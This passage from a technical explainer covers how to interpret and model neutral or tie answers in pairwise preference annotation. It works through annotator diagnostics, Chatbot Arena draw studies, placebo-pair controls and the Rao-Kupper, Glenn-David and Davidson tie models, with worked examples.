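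### Denoise, personalise or ask again

Knowing alpha and V could help a developer decide what to do about a pair that divides annotators. Saravanan and colleagues propose a simple rule with a threshold of 0.15 for each quantity:

1. If alpha is above the threshold, ask again with a richer question, or refrain from choosing a winner.
2. Otherwise, if V is above the threshold, personalise, so that people with different preferences can get different responses.
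3. Otherwise, treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

The neutral share comes first because collecting more information before acting is considered safer. In the running example, alpha is 0.30, so the rule requires asking again, whatever V is.

They tested the rule on 360 simulated pairs, 120 for each of the three actions. Pairs that called for averaging had an alpha and V of 0.02. Those that called for personalising had a V of 0.35, and those that called for asking again had an alpha of 0.35. The same values of mu appeared in all three groups, so forced votes gave no information about which action was right. Each pair had 512 single forced votes, plus between 2 and 64 repeated choices and the same number of answers with a neutral option.

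With forced votes alone, the best rule was to choose the same action every time, which is right for a third of the pairs. Adding repeats made it possible to identify the pairs that needed personalising, but the pairs that needed another question still looked like noise. Adding a neutral option instead made it possible to identify the pairs that needed another question, but not those that needed personalising. With only one of these additions, a rule could be right for at most two thirds of the pairs. Both were needed to reliably distinguish all three groups.

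The simulation confirms that the formulas work when their assumptions hold. It included no real annotators, who might remember an earlier answer, misunderstand a button or press "tie" to finish sooner. It also did not test whether the three actions lead to better models. For example, V can be high because the instructions never said whether accuracy or brevity mattered more, so half of the annotators put accuracy first and half put brevity first. Personalising would then preserve a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction could have removed.

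## Checking which processes are present in collected data

A team that wants to know why its annotators gave neutral answers usually starts with data it has already collected: a file of pairs, annotators, labels and perhaps timestamps. Several checks need only that file. Others require adding extra pairs to the next batch or asking annotators questions, which costs more.

The table shows how neutral answers should behave under each process. These predictions come from the definitions, and a pilot study could prove some of them wrong.

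| Process | As d moves away from zero | Concentrated in | Over a session | Time taken | Same pair again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Fewer | Certain items | Steady | Ordinary | Neutral again |
| Indistinguishability | Fewer | Close items, less discerning annotators | Steady, or fewer with practice | Long | Often changes |
| Conflict | May stay common | Items with a trade-off | Steady | Long | Usually neutral again |
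| Lack of knowledge | Little change | Certain annotators on certain subjects | Steady | Varies | Neutral again |
| Unclear criteria | Little change | Certain items, or the whole batch | Fewer as people settle on a reading | Long at first | May change |
| Judging against a standard | Little change | Items where both fail or both pass | Shifts if the standard shifts | Often short | Usually neutral again |
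| Effort saving | Little change, or slightly fewer | Certain annotators, long texts | More | Short | Varies |

### Neutral answers and the strength difference

The easiest check is to plot the share of neutral answers against estimated d. If people answer neutral because they compared the options and found them close, the curve should peak at zero and fall on both sides. A flat line suggests ignorance, unclear instructions or people who aren't reading.

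The way the analyst estimates d can create the peak. In the earlier example with 90 neutral answers out of 100, counting them as half votes cut A's share from 70% to 52%. The pair now looks close because so many people answered neutral, so the plot will show neutral answers clustering among close pairs. To avoid this, the analyst should estimate d from decisive votes only, preferably those of other annotators. Errors in d can instead flatten the curve, because some pairs that look close are not.

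*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that on chatbot ranking sites, draws reflect the user's query more than how close the two models are. The paper uses three public datasets: LMArena (106,000 comparisons among 55 text models), SearchArena (24,000 among 13 systems that search for information) and VisionArena (30,000 among 17 models that handle images). In each dataset, between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws.

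Tang and colleagues' first experiment used four rating systems: Elo, Glicko-2, an online version of Bradley-Terry, and TrueSkill. Each system processes the battles in order, predicting a win, loss or draw from the current ratings and then updating them. A draw normally pulls the two ratings together. In Elo, for example, a model with an expected score of 64% loses 0.14K points for a draw, where K sets the size of the updates. Tang and colleagues turned off the updates after draws but still required the systems to predict draws.

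| Rating system | SearchArena accuracy, with and without draw updates | VisionArena accuracy, with and without draw updates | Average relative gain, all three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94%, 45.03% | 42.80%, 45.07% | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.28%, 47.29% | 46.96%, 47.46% | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95%, 47.91% | 46.88%, 47.03% | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86%, 46.90% | 47.17%, 47.45% | 0.5% |

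The gains are small, but 18 of 23 comparisons were statistically significant. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so having less data does not explain the improvement. When Tang and colleagues varied how readily the systems predicted a draw, ignoring draw updates improved draw prediction at every setting, so the systems did not get better at predicting wins at the expense of draws.

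This is good evidence against pulling two ratings together after a draw, but weaker evidence that draws contain no information about the models, because a better update rule might extract some. TrueSkill, which already gives draws their own probability, improved the least when draws were ignored.

In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 rated the queries from 3,000 LMArena battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. The risk ratio for a draw was 1.37 for queries rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of battles are normally draws, a ratio of 1.37 means that 48% of these battles are. Tang and colleagues suggest that any model can answer a very easy query and that models tend to give the same answer to a highly objective one. The only other rating with a risk ratio significantly different from 1 was the highest for subjectivity, where draws were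 less common.

When all 106,000 battles were sorted by the gap between the two models' ratings, the risk ratio stayed close to 1 except in the tenth with the widest gaps, where it fell only to between 0.89 and 0.96.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. One language model produced the difficulty and subjectivity labels, and the paper reports no check against human labels. The two risk ratios may also partly describe the same queries, since a query like "What is the capital of France?" is both very easy and highly objective.

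The study also has a single category for draws. On an easy query both answers are likely to be good, while on a hard one both may be bad. Suppose that as queries get harder, "tie" falls from 30% of votes to 15% and "both are bad" rises from 5% to 20%. Draws would make up 35% of votes throughout, and difficulty would seem to have no effect.

Finally, a rating is an average over queries. If one model is much better at code and the other is much better at poetry, their ratings can be equal even though voters easily pick a winner in nearly every battle. Conversely, two models with very different ratings will still both answer correctly when asked for the capital of France. The gap between ratings is therefore a poor measure of d for any particular pair of answers.

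### Do model pairs tell a different story?

Lee found that ties were much more common between closely matched models. Among pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the correlation between the tie rate and the estimated margin (the distance of the winner's share from one half) was −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of 0.1 or less. Lee calculated the margins from decisive votes only, so the ties did not create the correlation by making the margins smaller.

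One explanation is that both findings could be true, with one applying to single battles and the other to pairs of models. Whether a single battle ends in a draw depends heavily on the query. Averaging over hundreds of queries for the same two models removes most of that variation, so the pair's draw rate depends mostly on how close the two models are.

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues averaged too. They grouped battles by rating gap, with thousands in each group, so if close models tied twice as often as distant ones, they should have seen it in their risk ratios.

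The range of gaps probably accounts for much of the rest. Take a threshold model with logistic error in which 35% of answers are neutral when d is 0:

| A's share of decisive votes | Neutral answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 69% | 32% |
| 82% | 26% |

In the LMArena data, the ratings predicted the winner of only about 61% of decisive battles, so most battles were probably near the top of this table, where the curve is nearly flat. Going from 35% to 32% gives a risk ratio of 0.92, within the range Tang and colleagues found for their widest gaps. We should therefore expect a flat line among models with close ratings even if closeness causes many of the draws. Lee's median margin was 0.32, which corresponds to the bottom row.

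The two studies also measured different things. Lee used the votes between two particular models, while Tang and colleagues used the difference between the models' overall ratings, which is a noisier guide to how the two compare. The draws in Tang and colleagues' data may also include more "both are bad" votes, which do not depend on d and might help explain why draws were so much more common there.

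The findings are therefore compatible, but neither shows which process produces a neutral answer. Lee's main analysis covers only 34 model pairs, and annotators saving effort can also give more neutral answers on close pairs.

A related check is to recompute the results with different codings of the neutral answers. Lee did this for the margin at the 10th percentile, meaning that a tenth of model pairs were closer:

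| Coding of ties | Margin | Judgments needed, as reported | Judgments needed, by Lee's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.133 | 186 | 149 |
| Half a vote each | 0.105 | 300 | 239 |
| Count against the first-listed model | 0.093 | 385 | 304 |

The last column applies the 2.63/δ² rule to the margins and does not match the numbers Lee reports. The paper's main results also give the margin with ties dropped as 0.082, not 0.133. The exact number of judgments needed is therefore uncertain, and the rule overstates it when ties count as half votes. Lee's broader conclusion, that close comparisons need many judgments, held under every coding. If a team's decision also stays the same under every coding, the team may not need to find out what the neutral answers meant.

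### Differences between items, annotators and sessions

The next check is to calculate the neutral rate for each item and each annotator. If most people answer neutral on the same few items, the cause is probably in those items or their instructions. If a few people answer neutral on everything, the cause is more likely to be low effort, habit or a high threshold for reporting a difference. Lack of knowledge should appear as particular people answering neutral on particular topics, as with Joan, who would answer neutral on tenancy law but perhaps not on cooking.

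Small samples make these rates look more varied than they are. Suppose every answer has a 30% chance of being neutral, regardless of item or annotator. With four annotators per item, about 8% of items will get three or four neutral answers. An annotator who judges only 20 pairs could have a rate anywhere between 10% and 50%. The analyst should therefore compare the observed spread with the spread expected by chance before looking for causes. Unequal assignments can also mislead, since an annotator who was given most of the close pairs will have a high neutral rate even if they use the neutral option the same way as everyone else.

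Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk provide a more general check on annotators. Their software calculates how likely each person's answers are, given everyone else's, and converts this into a score for how unusual those answers are. They suggest inspecting the data of anyone who scores near or above 1.5. In their example, 18 people compared methods for displaying video, and one scored 2.72. This person disagreed with the others about three of the methods but otherwise answered much as they did, so Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk kept the data. They advise inspecting data in this way instead of excluding people automatically.

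The same advice applies to neutral answers. An annotator who gives unusually many neutral answers might be careless, or might be the only one who knows that both responses rely on a repealed law.

If the file records the order of the judgments, the analyst can also check whether the neutral rate climbs during a session. A climb suggests fatigue, in line with the survey experiments in which "no opinion" was more common late in the interview. But later items may also be harder, so it's best to give each annotator a different random order.

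Pooling annotators can make the neutral rate appear to drift even when no annotator's rate has changed. Suppose half the annotators answer neutral on 10% of pairs throughout and stop after 50 pairs, while the other half answer neutral on 40% throughout and continue to 300. The pooled rate is 25% for the first 50 pairs and 40% after that. Comparing each person's early answers with their own later ones avoids this mistake.

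### Response times

A neutral answer given too quickly cannot come from a careful comparison. Two responses totaling 600 words take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An annotator who presses "tie" after eight seconds has not read them in full, though they may have noticed that both refuse to answer.

Slow neutral answers are harder to interpret. An annotator may take a long time because they are torn between two responses or because they are searching for a difference too small to find. An annotator who lacks the knowledge to judge might realise this immediately or only after ten minutes of trying. Response times are therefore better for identifying annotators who skip the comparison than for working out why the others answered neutral.

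The most useful comparison is between an annotator's response times on neutral answers and on decisive ones, adjusted for text length, because it keeps fast readers from looking careless. If all of a person's answers are fast, the votes for A and B are as suspect as the neutral ones. Medians are safer than averages because people leave browser tabs open during breaks. Annotators who know about a minimum time may also wait for it to pass before clicking.

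### Repeats and tests of discrimination

Showing some pairs twice costs more, but the repeated votes let the team estimate persistent disagreement from the covariance described earlier and see which neutral answers are stable. An annotator who missed a small difference the first time, for example, may well notice it the second time. A stable neutral answer does not prove that the annotator was careful, because someone who always presses "tie" also gives stable answers.

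Market researchers have used repeats for a similar purpose for decades. Marketing researcher Moody points out that one round of tasting cannot show whether a nearly even split comes from divided tastes or from people who can't tell the products apart. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compares ways of using repeated trials to estimate both how well people tell products apart and what they really prefer. One design uses four paired comparisons. Another uses two triangle tests, in which people pick the odd one out of three samples, followed by one paired comparison.

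A triangle test, in which annotators pick the odd one out of three items, could help with images or audio. An annotator who can pick out the odd recording but has no preference has noticed the difference, so indifference or conflict is a more likely explanation. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2018), a poster from the sensory-testing company Compusense, Lam, King and colleagues had 90 consumers try pairs of chips and fruit drinks. Both people who could tell the samples apart and people who could not sometimes chose "no preference". The test is of little use for text, because anyone can spot which of three answers has different words, even if they miss the difference in quality.

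### Identical pairs as controls

Food researchers call pairs of identical samples placebo pairs, and they have found that people often state a preference between them anyway.

In an early experiment, researchers mailed people two cigarettes from the same production run. About 40% preferred one, 40% preferred the other and 20% had no preference. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave identical samples to more than 2,000 consumers and did not always find the same split. When American consumers compared potato chips and had one "no preference" option, about 70% preferred one of the samples and 30% chose "no preference", whether that option came first, second or third on the answer sheet.

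Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans, and offering two or three neutral options increased neutral answers to as much as 60%. If a project splits "tie" into several buttons halfway through, the neutral share might therefore double without any change in the outputs.

In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) found that most people who tasted identical chips, orange juices or cookies stated a false preference. They treat these answers as a measure of the pressure a test puts on people to have an opinion. In *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020) call the resulting tendency to state a preference "preference bias".

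Identical pairs provide a baseline that can correct for this bias. Suppose that on identical pairs, 35% of people choose each side and 30% answer neutral. On a real pair, 55% choose A, 12% answer neutral and 33% choose B. Assume that people with a preference always state it, and that people without one behave as they do on identical pairs. Then:

- 12% is 0.30 times the share of people without a preference, so that share is 40%.
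- Of those 40 people in every 100, 12 answer neutral and 14 choose each side.
- Subtracting 14 from each side leaves 41 real preferences for A and 19 for B.

A therefore has 68% of the real preferences, compared with 62.5% of the raw decisive votes. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) uses a fuller model to estimate the response bias and the true difference together from real and identical pairs.

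The baseline can also reveal a divided population. If a real pair splits 45% for A, 10% neutral and 45% for B, the neutral share is well below the 30% for identical pairs, which suggests that people can see a difference but disagree about which option is better. Ennis and Ennis proposed in 2012 that researchers establish such a baseline, which they called an identicality norm, for each type of product and use it for this purpose even when each person answers only once.

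Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) showed in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that the original test produces too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample, because the norm is itself an estimate. If 100 people judge the real pair and another 100 judge the identical pair to set the norm, a test that treats the norm as exact will find a nonexistent difference about 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Christensen and colleagues compared five tests that use both samples and identified two that work well at ordinary sample sizes.

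Researchers can also use identical pairs to screen people. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues, 2014) describes them as a way to find out how many consumers respond to something other than the product. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) discusses removing people who avoid the neutral option, but this shrinks the sample. In the potato chip experiment, where 70% of people stated false preferences, only 30% would remain.

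The main weakness of pairs of identical answers is that they catch only annotators who choose "tie" too rarely. Someone who chooses it too often goes undetected, because "tie" is always the right response to these pairs. A designer should therefore also plant pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer and the same answer with its main fact reversed, using facts that every annotator will know.

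Identical paragraphs are easier to recognise as a test than identical chips, which have to be tasted, so annotators may behave better on them than on ordinary pairs. Changing a few words disguises the copy, but then someone might reasonably prefer one wording. The controls also need the same buttons and the same kind of annotators as the real task, because both greatly affected the results for chips.

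### Asking a sample of annotators why

The most expensive check is to ask annotators for their reasons. A random sample of 100 neutral answers is enough for a rough estimate. If 40% of the sample say they didn't know enough to judge, the true share among all neutral answers is probably between 30% and 50%. The question should come right after the judgment, while the annotator still remembers it.

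Annotators do not always know or admit why they gave a neutral answer, so it helps to ask a question that requires having read the responses, such as what the most important difference between the two is. An annotator who was torn can usually name an advantage of each response. The answers won't distinguish annotators who saw no difference from those who didn't read the responses, because both will struggle to name one.

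The team can also change the task, for example by adding a rule about priorities, and see whether annotators' answers change. Giving the same pairs to experts can reveal that the annotators lacked knowledge, particularly if the experts agree on a winner and can point to an error the annotators missed. If the experts only slightly prefer one response, the annotators may have known enough but overlooked a small difference.

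### Two annotators with the same neutral rate

In this invented dataset, Beth and Karim each judge the same 200 pairs in different random orders, and each answers neutral 60 times. The analyst uses other people's decisive votes to classify 100 pairs as close and 100 as clear. The team has also planted control pairs, and later asks each person to judge 20 of their neutral pairs again.

| Check | Beth | Karim |
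|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers on close pairs | 48 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Neutral answers on clear pairs | 12 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Neutral answers in the first half of the session | 29 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Neutral answers in the second half | 31 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Median time for a neutral answer | 74 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Median time for naming a winner | 52 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Neutral answers on identical pairs | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
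| Neutral answers on pairs with an obvious winner | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Neutral again on a repeated pair | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Most common reason given | "Each is better in an important way" (7 of 10) | "No difference that matters" (8 of 10) |

Beth's neutral answers are concentrated in close pairs and take her longer than her other answers, and she usually repeats them when she sees the same pair again. She is clearly comparing the responses. This pattern fits either conflict or differences near the limit of what she can notice, but the reasons she gives make conflict more likely.

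Karim's neutral answers are almost unrelated to how close the pair is, and they become much more common as the session goes on. He takes nine seconds over them and misses six obvious winners. He is probably saving effort, even though his stated reason sounds reasonable and he does nearly as well as Beth on identical pairs.

Combining the two annotators would hide this. Together they answer neutral on 40% of close pairs and 21% of clear ones, which looks as if both sometimes can't see small differences.

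Splitting Karim's answers by both closeness and time is more useful. In the first half, he answers neutral on 11 of 50 close pairs and 3 of 50 clear ones, so he seems to be comparing the options. In the second half, he answers neutral on 20 of 50 close pairs and 26 of 50 clear ones. A mixture model could estimate how likely each answer is to come from either process, but the team can already keep his first hundred judgments and have someone else redo the rest.

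## Models with one threshold for ties

Beth gave most of her neutral answers on close pairs and none on pairs with an obvious winner. Three classical models describe this pattern with one parameter in addition to the latent strengths. Each model assigns probabilities to A, B and the neutral answer, so an analyst can fit all the answers without dropping or splitting the neutral ones.

### A band around zero

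Adding random error to perception turns the just noticeable difference described earlier into a full statistical model. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) adds this error and assumes a tie whenever the perceived difference lies between −t and t. W. A. Glenn and H. A. David published the model in 1960.

The annotator names A when d plus the error is above t, which happens when the error exceeds t − d. Let the error follow a normal bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let Φ(x) be the probability that it falls below x. Then:

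- P(A wins) = Φ(d − t)
- P(B wins) = Φ(−d − t)
- P(neutral) = Φ(t − d) − Φ(−t − d)

Setting t to 0 removes the neutral answers and leaves Thurstone's model.

In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper combined the same band with the logistic error behind the Bradley-Terry model. With σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the probabilities become:

- P(A wins) = σ(d − t)
- P(B wins) = σ(−d − t)
- P(neutral) = 1 − σ(d − t) − σ(−d − t)

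Papers often write the model with the weights w and with θ = exp(t):

- P(A wins) = w_A / (w_A + θ w_B)
- P(B wins) = w_B / (w_B + θ w_A)
- P(neutral) = (θ² − 1) w_A w_B / [(w_A + θ w_B)(w_B + θ w_A)]

The probability that an option is preferred is its weight divided by the sum of its own weight and θ times the other option's weight. The neutral answer gets the remaining probability. When θ is 1, no probability remains for the neutral answer, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

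*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) treats both models as the three-answer case of a more general model, which has a cutpoint between each pair of neighbouring answers on a graded scale. A project that also collects "slightly better" and "much better" can therefore use the same method with more cutpoints.

### Davidson's model

In the Rao-Kupper model, the threshold changes the ratio of wins. If A has three times the weight of B and θ is 1.884, A wins 61% of the time and B 15%, a ratio of about 4 to 1. R. R. Davidson wanted the ratio to stay at 3 to 1, as it does under Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues explain that his 1970 model requires P(A wins) / P(B wins) to equal w_A / w_B, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

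The rest is algebra. If the wins are in the ratio w_A to w_B, then P(A wins) = k w_A and P(B wins) = k w_B for some number k. The geometric mean of the two is k √(w_A w_B), so P(neutral) = k ν √(w_A w_B), where ν sets how common ties are. The three must add up to 1, which fixes k:

- P(A wins) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + ν √(w_A w_B))
- P(B wins) = w_B / (w_A + w_B + ν √(w_A w_B))
- P(neutral) = ν √(w_A w_B) / (w_A + w_B + ν √(w_A w_B))

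Dividing the top and bottom of the last line by √(w_A w_B) gives the tie probability in terms of d:

P(neutral) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

For two options of equal strength this is ν / (2 + ν). (Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this formula has ν, so their values are half as large.)

The model has no literal threshold, because it does not describe what the annotator perceives. But increasing ν, like increasing t, makes neutral answers more common at every d.

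### Fitting the example by hand

In Davidson's model, d depends only on the ratio of wins. For the running example of 42, 30 and 28, this gives d = ln(42/28) = 0.405. The tie parameter is the neutral count divided by the geometric mean of the wins, or 30 / √(42 × 28) = 0.875.

*A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties* (Weng, 1960) gives a method for calculating d and t in the band models. It adds the neutral answers to both sides, so that A has 72% and B has 58%, and converts each percentage to the scale of the error. Half the difference between the converted values is d, and half their sum is t.

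On the logistic scale, ln(72/28) is 0.944 and ln(58/42) is 0.323. This gives the Rao-Kupper values d = 0.311 and t = 0.634, so θ = 1.884. On the normal scale, the two numbers are 0.583 and 0.202, which gives the Glenn-David values d = 0.190 and t = 0.392.

Glenn-David's d is smaller mainly because its unit is larger. Agresti points out that the logistic error has a standard deviation of about 1.8, compared with 1 for the normal error. For fairly even votes like these, multiplying Glenn-David's d by 1.6 brings it closer to the logistic model's d.

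The difference between 0.311 and 0.405 matters more, because both numbers are on the logistic scale. In Davidson's model, d is 0.405 and describes only the people who named a winner, so it equals the value you would get by dropping the neutral answers. The Rao-Kupper value of 0.311 describes what all the annotators perceived. If they had no neutral option and chose the item they perceived as better, however slightly, 57.7% would choose A.

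If the neutral annotators tossed a fair coin instead, Bradley-Terry would give the 0.282 found earlier. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) derive the general form of this shrinkage for the Rao-Kupper model. It always moves d towards zero, by at most ln((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.19 here.

With the fitted parameters, the tie probability falls as follows. The Glenn-David column uses d/1.6 to put it on roughly the same scale.

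| d | Glenn-David | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 15% | 14% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 16% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 10% |

### What further pairs can show

All three models reproduce 42, 30 and 28 exactly. With the total fixed, a single pair gives only two free numbers, and each model has two parameters to fit them. The fit would be just as exact if every neutral answer came from an annotator who wasn't paying attention.

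A second pair helps only if the models share parameters between pairs. Suppose B against C also gives 42 votes for B, 30 neutral and 28 for C, and the tie parameter stays the same. The d for A against C is then twice the d for A against B, so each model makes a testable prediction for A against C. But all three predict nearly the same result, with 49 to 50 votes for A, 28 to 29 neutral and 22 for C.

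Lopsided pairs are more useful for telling the models apart. If A wins 95% of the decisive votes, Davidson's model predicts 16% neutral answers, Glenn-David 13% and Rao-Kupper 10%. A couple of hundred answers on such a pair would begin to show whether Davidson or Rao-Kupper fits better.

The choice of model has rarely mattered in practice. The original papers on all three models used the same experiment, in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. Agresti fitted seven-answer versions of the models to the experiment's ten pairs of brands, and all three fitted well. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) says that Rao-Kupper and Davidson give very similar results, so he considers the choice between them a matter of intuitive appeal.

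Weng tested whether the Glenn-David model, which has one threshold, fits data from twelve experiments with colours and four with food products. A correct model should fail the test about one time in ten, but Glenn-David failed in seven of the sixteen experiments. Replacing the normal curve with a differently shaped one did not fix any of the seven failures, so the shape of the error was probably not the cause.

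Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, provides an example detailed enough to show where such a model goes wrong. In a survey of 303 economics students in Vienna, each compared six universities as places to spend a semester abroad, and could express no preference. Cattelan's Glenn-David fit puts the threshold at 0.153. Combined with the fitted strengths, this threshold predicts a neutral share for every pair:

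| Pair | Predicted neutral share | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| London and Stockholm | 7% | 6% |
| London and Paris | 11% | 9% |
| St. Gallen and Barcelona | 12% | 8% |
| St. Gallen and Stockholm | 12% | 17% |
| Milan and Barcelona | 12% | 22% |

The model correctly predicts few neutral answers for London and Stockholm, the most lopsided pair. But it can predict at most about 12% for any pair, and 22% of the answers for Milan and Barcelona were neutral, far more than chance would explain. St. Gallen and Barcelona were even more closely matched (144 votes to 134), yet only 8% of the answers for that pair were neutral. Perhaps many students saw Milan and Barcelona as interchangeable, or spoke neither Italian nor Spanish and ruled out both, but the counts don't show which.

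The misfit had little effect on the ranking. Cattelan also fitted Thurstone's model with each neutral answer split into half votes, and the order of the universities and the distances between them were almost the same. However, only 11% of the answers were neutral, and Cattelan warns that the results can differ when more are neutral.

### Thresholds that vary

The obvious repair is to let the threshold vary. Each annotator i can have a threshold t_i, while all of them share the same strengths:

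P(i names A) = σ(d − t_i)

Twenty judgments are too few to estimate an individual annotator's threshold reliably, so analysts usually assume that thresholds follow a bell curve across annotators and estimate its centre and width. This pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the average. Cattelan describes work by Ulf Böckenholt that takes this approach and also lets thresholds depend on an annotator's characteristics.

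Ignoring variation in annotators' thresholds can lead an analyst to choose the wrong model. Suppose half the annotators have a threshold of 0.2 and half have 1.5. Together they give 37% neutral answers at d = 0 and 9.5% at d = 3. A Rao-Kupper model with a single threshold that matches the 37% predicts only 7.5% at d = 3. An analyst could mistake the slower decline in the pooled data for evidence in favour of Davidson.

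Thresholds can also depend on the items. Cattelan cites a 1992 model of chess by Robert Henery in which the threshold depends on who is playing. In annotation, two long legal answers might need a wider threshold than two short jokes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* found that the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models needed further adaptation to suit Chatbot Arena's votes.

Item thresholds would not fully explain the Vienna data, however. Wide thresholds for Milan and Barcelona should produce extra neutral answers whenever either university appears, but only 9% of students were neutral between Milan and St. Gallen, and 8% between Barcelona and St. Gallen. The extra neutral answers seem to be specific to the pairing of Milan with Barcelona. Giving every pair its own threshold would reproduce them, but the model would then fit any share of neutral answers, so that share could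 no longer be used to test it.

Even with the right thresholds, an analyst who treats a thousand answers from ten people as independent will be too confident in the estimates. Agresti notes that the estimated strengths still approach the right values if the model holds, but their standard errors are wrong.

### Wide threshold or weak discrimination

*A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes the threshold as reflecting a judge's inability to discriminate between two items. That is one reason for a wide threshold, but a perceptive annotator may also have one because they consider small differences not worth reporting. Poor discrimination can also show up in the error instead. To separate the two, give each annotator a discrimination k, which multiplies d:

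- P(A wins) = σ(kd − t)
- P(B wins) = σ(−kd − t)

An annotator with a small k gets little information from a real difference. Here are three annotators on a pair of equal options and on a pair where A is clearly better, with the percentages for A, neutral and B:

| Annotator | k | t | When d = 0 | When d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.63 | 35, 31, 35 | 91, 6, 3 |
| Wide threshold | 1 | 1.5 | 18, 64, 18 | 82, 17, 1 |
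| Weak discrimination | 1/3 | 0.63 | 35, 31, 35 | 59, 25, 16 |

On the clear pair, both unusual annotators give more neutral answers than the ordinary one, so the neutral share alone does not distinguish them from each other. They differ in how often they vote for B, the weaker option. The annotator with a wide threshold almost never picks B, because only a large error could carry their judgment across the whole neutral band. The annotator with weak discrimination picks B 16% of the time. On equal options, the ordinary annotator and the one with weak discrimination have the same answer shares.

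An analyst therefore needs pairs with a range of known differences, estimated from other people's votes. An annotator may also vote for the "weaker" option because their tastes differ, which repeated pairs can help to reveal.

### Order effects

To model a bias towards the answer shown first, add a number b to d when A comes first, and subtract it when A comes second:

- P(A wins when first) = σ(d + b − t)
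- P(A wins when second) = σ(d − b − t)

Bradley calls this a multiplicative order effect because adding b to d multiplies the ratio of the weights by exp(b). He prefers it to an additive version, which adds directly to the win probability and needs awkward limits to keep that probability between 0 and 1.

An order effect shifts the peak in neutral answers away from equal strength. If b is 0.5 and A comes first, neutral answers are most common when A is worse than B by 0.5, because the advantage of coming first then offsets the difference in quality. An analyst who leaves b out of the model would misread those answers as evidence that A and B are equally good.

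Bradley also notes that showing each order equally often does not cancel the effect exactly. Suppose there are no ties, d is 1 and b is 1. A wins 88% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second, which averages to 69%. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula converts that average to d = 0.80. Balancing the order still keeps either option from gaining an unfair advantage, but only a model that includes b recovers the true value of d.

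### The near-zero assumption

Without an order effect, a neutral answer is most likely at d = 0 in all three models, whatever the threshold. All three therefore assume that, after adjustment for the threshold, a neutral answer is evidence that d is near zero. Chen and colleagues show that ties also push d towards zero during training under both Rao-Kupper and Davidson, and more strongly under Rao-Kupper.

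On a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same d as dropping the neutral answers, but when several pairs share one tie parameter, it counts each neutral answer as half a vote for each option. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) shows that the fit then depends on each option's wins plus half its ties, and on the total number of ties. If every option meets every other equally often, the model ranks them as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie, although the distances between options differ from those in a half-vote fit.

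An invented example shows what this does when the assumption fails. On a pair of short answers, 54 annotators choose A, 10 are neutral and 36 choose B. On a pair of long answers the annotators would have split in the same way, but 44 of the 100 press "tie" without reading. The other 56 split in nearly the same proportions as before, so the file contains 30 votes for A, 50 neutral answers and 20 votes for B. The true d is the same for both pairs, but the estimates are not:

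| Model | d for the short pair | d for the long pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, separate thresholds | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Rao-Kupper, shared threshold | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Davidson, separate tie parameters | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Davidson, shared tie parameter | 0.52 | 0.29 |

With a shared threshold, the skipped comparisons make the estimated difference between the long answers too small and the estimated difference between the short answers too large, even though nobody skipped the short pair. The threshold has to be wide enough to account for the 50 neutral answers on the long pair. With a threshold that wide, the model can only fit the 10 neutral answers on the short pair by estimating a large difference between those answers.

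The same counts could come from conflict. Suppose that nobody skips the long pair, but 44 annotators are torn because A covers more and B is clearer. The estimates would be identical, because the models use only the counts. A small d is easier to defend here than for skipped comparisons, since torn annotators have at least found neither answer better. But it would still imply that a slight improvement to either answer should be enough to make them prefer it. It would also understate the preference among the other annotators, who favour A by three to two on both pairs.

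*Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) proposes estimating the strengths first and then holding them fixed while estimating the tie parameter. This keeps the tie parameter from distorting the strengths, but the result still depends on how the first stage handles neutral answers. Dropping them gives both pairs 0.41, while splitting them into half votes gives the short pair 0.36 and the long pair 0.20.

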